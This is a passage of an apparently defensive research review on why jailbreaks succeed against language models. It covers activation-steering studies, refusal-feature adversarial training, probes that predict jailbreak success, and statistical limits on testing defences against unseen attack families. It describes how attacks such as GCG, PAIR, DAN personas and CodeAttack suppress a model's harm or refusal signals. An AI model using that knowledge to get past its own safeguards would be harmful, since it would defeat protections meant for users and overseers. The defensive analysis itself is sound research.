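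### One correction that undoes many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how different jailbreaks change a model's activations. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Let *h(x)* be the activations at the end of a plain request *x*, and *w<sub>j</sub>(x)* the same request inside a jailbreak of type *j*. The jailbreak vector is the average change over a set *D* of 282 requests:

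$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h(w_j(x))-h(x)\big]$$

They then took prompts on which a jailbreak had succeeded and subtracted one of these vectors from the model's activations as it processed the prompt and wrote its answer. If different jailbreaks worked in unrelated ways, subtracting a vector from one type should do little to stop another type.

The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that still succeeded on the four models in the main analysis, averaged over all vectors. Without any subtraction, every figure would be 100%.

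| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

The vectors transferred almost completely between jailbreak types. On three models, even the vector from optimised strings, which are mostly unreadable, stopped all the tested jailbreaks, including those in ordinary language.

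The middle column shows how well the jailbreak vectors worked after Ball and colleagues removed their harmfulness component, which they computed from the difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. The vectors became much less effective on three of the four models, so these jailbreaks seem to work largely by making a request look less harmful to the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the component hardly mattered on the fourth model, MPT, and the jailbreaks that lowered apparent harm the most were not the most successful.

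Subtracting a jailbreak vector may also work simply by pushing the model towards refusing, which would undo any jailbreak, however it worked. The harmfulness vector has this effect, since adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Ball and colleagues did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, and on Qwen the subtraction lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 16 points. The experiment shows that one correction can stop many kinds of jailbreak, but not that they share a cause. It also left out encoded requests and conversations over several turns, which might have been the hardest to correct.

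*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that takes images as well as text. A jailbreak direction estimated from one dataset protected the model on other datasets about as well as directions estimated from those datasets, with attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about new attacks because the comparison changed the dataset but kept the attack format, so it mostly tested new requests.

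### Training without the main warning signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built a training method on the idea of a shared mechanism. Their "refusal feature" is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Despite the name, it is nearly the same as Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector. One difference is that Yu, Do and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from separate datasets, so their feature may partly reflect which dataset a request came from.

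Yu and colleagues studied four attacks on three models: two automated searches for attack text (GCG and AutoDAN), PAIR, and a set of human-written templates. All four shifted the models' activations away from the refusal feature. Resetting the feature to its usual value for harmful requests almost entirely stopped the attacks from working.

Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes the model to refuse while this feature is missing. For a harmful request *x* with activations *H(x)*, a refusal *y* and the refusal feature *R*, it minimises

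$$-p\,\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,H(x)-R\big)-(1-p)\,\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,H(x)\big)$$

where *p* is the probability of removing the feature at a given step. A further term trains the model to answer harmless requests. Where invariant risk minimization looks for signals that stay constant, ReFAT removes the one that attacks usually suppress, so that the model has to learn other ways of recognising harm. It still assumes a constant, namely that future attacks will suppress the same signal.

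Yu and colleagues also tested ordinary refusal training on the same data, a baseline that the AttentionSwitch study lacked. The 5,000 harmful requests in that data were apparently all plain, so all four attacks count as held out. They also tested continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches during training for small changes to the model's representation of the input that do the most damage. It makes no assumption about a refusal feature. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged here over the four attacks.

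| Model | No further training | Ordinary refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

ReFAT beat ordinary refusal training by 9 to 23 points without increasing over-refusal. Models trained with the two methods answered shares of harmless XSTest questions that were within about a point of each other. This gain is much better controlled than most in the literature on jailbreak defences.

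The baseline also shows how well training on plain requests protects a model against well-known attacks, which the AttentionSwitch results left open. On Mistral, this ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate of human-written templates from 72.9% to 15.3%, but that of GCG only from 63.5% to 57.5%.

CAT achieved most of ReFAT's improvement without using the refusal feature, so the results are stronger evidence for training against damaging internal changes in general than for the theory of a single shared mechanism. Yu and colleagues also chose their settings partly on small subsets of HarmBench, which supplied half of the test requests, so the scores may be slightly too good.

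After ReFAT training, the Llama model still sometimes complied when an attack pushed it into another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had used ordinary English instructions as the harmless examples when computing the refusal feature, and they suggest using more varied ones. A signal that looks constant across attacks in standard English may not be constant across languages.

### Predicting which attempts will succeed

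Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a shared mechanism in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, then trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

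Kirch and colleagues then left each of the most successful attacks out of the probes' training in turn. On four of the five models, the probes' average accuracy on the left-out attacks was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe, when guessing would give 50%. On the fifth, Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, it was 74% to 79%. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, but accept that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

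The low accuracies may exaggerate the differences between attacks. The probes trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but each test on an attack left out of training seems to include all 300 attempts, most of which failed on most models. On Llama-3.2-3B, no attack succeeded on more than 14% of requests, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes averaged 55% to 64%. They may have found a useful signal but still predicted success far too often, a threshold problem like the one Fomin's detector had on HarmBench. The AUC for each left-out attack would show whether the probes found a useful signal.

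Even if the differences are as large as they look, the studies don't directly conflict, because they measured different things. A push towards refusal can stop many jailbreaks even if the signs that predict a jailbreak's success differ from one to the next. Kirch and colleagues also used one of their probes, trained on many attacks, to guide changes to the activations. These changes cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8% on average, while fine-tuning on the same data cut it to 11.8%. Kirch and colleagues did not test the changes on attacks missing from the probe's training.

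A direct test would compute a correction from all families but one and apply it to the remaining family, using the same models and attacks for both prediction and correction. It would also need harmless requests in the same templates, to check that the correction responds to harm.

### Several partial constants

*HARC* (2026) challenges the idea of a single mechanism by separating two signals that the earlier studies had largely combined, one indicating whether the model recognises harm and the other whether it is about to refuse.

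| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (gives the model a persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewords the request) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (disguises the request as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result is odd, since an active refusal signal should produce a refusal. Still, the pattern suggests why training might carry over to some attack families and not others. Training a model to detect harm better would do little against a persona attack if the model already detects the harm but doesn't refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews other work that suggests the same, including studies that found several independent refusal directions.

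The harmful answer is another possible constant, since a jailbreak must produce one to succeed, whatever it does to the prompt. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models use a separate mechanism to write such answers and that different kinds of harm share it. A defence aimed at this mechanism would need to assume less about how the attack works. But models may not use the same mechanism under every attack technique, even if they use it for both fraud and violence, so this defence would also need tests on attack families that weren't used to develop it.

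The most plausible reading of this evidence is that jailbreaks exploit a few shared weaknesses in the model, with each family using some of them. If so, safety training can carry over to a new family that uses a weakness the training has repaired. Nobody can tell from the activations alone how many future families will use one.

### How many families training needs

A feature that stays the same across attacks helps little if the training data contain too few attack families to reveal it. With two families, many irrelevant cues will happen to be the same in both. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the disappointing benchmark record to having too few training domains. DomainBed's datasets have only three to six domains each.

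Their theorem concerns excess error, the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest error possible. It assumes that the *E* training domains are a random draw from a larger population and that the learner has unlimited data from each. Even then, for any learning method, there is some population of domains on which the expected excess error is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{E\,h},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right)$$

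Here *m* is the number of distinct inputs in the constructed example, *h* ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the domains agree more about the labels, and *c* is a fixed constant. When the domains agree little, the square root is the smaller term, so halving the bound takes four times as many domains. More examples from the same domains would not lower it. By analogy, adding a million more prompts from the same attack families to refusal training would not replace adding new families.

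The theorem is weaker as an explanation of DomainBed than the title implies. It covers the least favourable population, and nothing shows that photographs and sketches are such a population. It also requires at least as many training domains as the classifier's VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is), which for a deep network is far more than six. Wang, Wu and Zhang suggest that the error might be higher with fewer domains but don't prove it. Since they give no value for *c*, a developer can't use the formula to work out how many attack families are enough.

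Their experiments are more useful. They trained nine methods on versions of Colored MNIST with up to 192 domains, using default settings and five random seeds. In the test domain, colour did not help predict the label, and the best achievable accuracy was 75%. These are some of the results, in per cent, under training-domain validation.

| Training domains | Ordinary training | MLDG | CORAL | IRM |
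|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

More domains helped every method in the table, and most of the gain for ordinary training came by the tenth domain. The specialised methods did not pull far ahead. With 192 domains, MLDG led ordinary training by 0.2 points, so a shortage of domains doesn't seem to explain the lack of a large advantage.

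The variety of the domains probably mattered as much as their number. The researchers drew the relation between colour and label at random from the full range, so it averaged out over many domains, and shape predicted the label better in the pooled data. If colour had matched the label in 80% to 90% of cases in every domain, it would have remained the more accurate cue with 192 domains, as it was with two. Similarly, a hundred variations on role-play may teach a model less about new attacks than ten families of attack that have little in common.

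### What a clean test can show

The number of families also limits what a test can establish. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a family defeats the model if its attack success rate exceeds 10%. If a share *q* of all families would defeat the model, and the developer tests *n* families drawn at random, the chance that none of them does is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

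$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Families tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the share that would defeat the model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that resists all five attack families tested could still be vulnerable to almost half of all families. With 30 families tested, one failure would raise the upper bound on that share from about 10% to 15%.

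Similarities between attack families reduce the effective number of independent tests further. If AttentionSwitch had passed on all six of its unseen attacks and they were independent, the bound would be 39%. But five of the six search for optimised strings, and counting those five as one family leaves two families and raises the bound to 78%.

These bounds favor the developer because they assume that attack families are drawn at random, and no complete list of families exists to draw from. Developers test the families they know about, which are often public or easy to automate. Future families may differ from these in the ways that make them hard to anticipate.

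### Average, quantile and worst-case risk

Robey treats random drawing as an explicit assumption in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), a paper with Cian Eastwood and colleagues that became a chapter of the thesis. Let $R^e(f)$ be the risk of model *f* in domain *e*. For a jailbreak defence, this could be the attack success rate for one family. There are three ways to summarise it over a population of domains:

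$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_e\big[R^e(f)\big]$$

$$\text{quantile at level }\alpha=\min\big\{t:\Pr_e[R^e(f)\le t]\ge\alpha\big\}$$

$$\text{worst case}=\max_e R^e(f)$$

A 90% quantile of 5% would mean that the attack success rate is at most 5% for at least 90% of attack families. Setting α to 0.5 gives the median, and values closer to 1 approach the worst case.

Robey argues for the quantile because a good average can hide serious failures, while preparing for the worst case sacrifices too much to guard against unlikely events. The proposed method estimates the distribution of risks from the training domains, extends it a little beyond the largest risk observed, and minimises the chosen quantile. On a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains, the highest risk in any domain was 16.04 with ordinary training and 7.16 when minimising the 99% quantile. The average risk rose only from 0.051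 to 0.053.

Robey suggests another interpretation of DomainBed, that specialised methods did produce gains but these were hidden by averages. The molecule results show that this can happen. But DomainBed's datasets have too few domains to compare high quantiles, so the suggestion remains untested there.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two jailbreak defences. In an invented example with ten equally common attack families, defence A has an attack success rate of 1% against nine families and 80% against the tenth, while defence B has a rate of 10% against each. Defence A has the lower average rate, at 8.9%, but its worst-case rate is 80%, compared with 10% for defence B.

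| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.9% | 10% |
| 90% quantile | 1% | 10% |
| Worst family | 80% | 10% |
| Attacker tries all ten families on each request | 82% | 65% |

A looks better than B by the average and much better by the quantile. An attacker who knows about the tenth family will always use it, so the average over ten families has little to do with the result. The last row assumes that the families succeed or fail independently on each request. For B, the attacker succeeds far more often than any single family does, because different families work on different requests.

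An attacker doesn't need inside knowledge to move the relevant measure in this direction. If a share *q* of families defeats the model, someone who tries *k* random ones has a chance of

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

of finding at least one that does. With *q* at 10%, roughly the most that 30 clean tests allow, 20 tries would succeed 88% of the time. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would need *q* to be about 0.5%, so the 99.5% quantile is the one that matters. Establishing this with the clean-test formula would take about 570 independent families without a single failure. Ball and colleagues used 26 types of jailbreak, and Kirch and colleagues used 35 methods.

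### Attackers who study the defence

Real attackers also learn from what they try. Robey describes the quantile approach as "robust but non-adversarial" and illustrates it with a developer who trains on data from 100 randomly chosen hospitals before deploying a system in all of them. Hospitals don't change their scanners because a classifier handles them well, but attackers abandon techniques that a defence blocks and develop those that nearly work, so they end up looking for the rare failures.

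In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They argue that real attacks will inevitably fall outside a defence's training distribution. On this view, even a perfect test on held-out attack families would not measure how well a defence handles new attacks, because those families existed before the defence did.

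A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not try to measure how much work that took. They accept that detectors can stop "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Someone who copies a template from a website may give up when it fails. An attacker who tries attack families at random needs about two attempts on average to find one that works if 45% of them defeat the model, but 100 if only 1% do, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice.

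The argument that safety training helps by making attacks harder to find is weaker when attackers share their discoveries. One skilled person can do the difficult search and publish the result for everyone else to copy, as happened with many early jailbreaks. The protection then lasts until the first publication, and the damage afterwards depends on how quickly the developer adapts. A developer who defends a safety-training method with this argument should therefore measure how long skilled attackers take to find a first working attack, and compare that with the time they need against the same model after ordinary refusal training.
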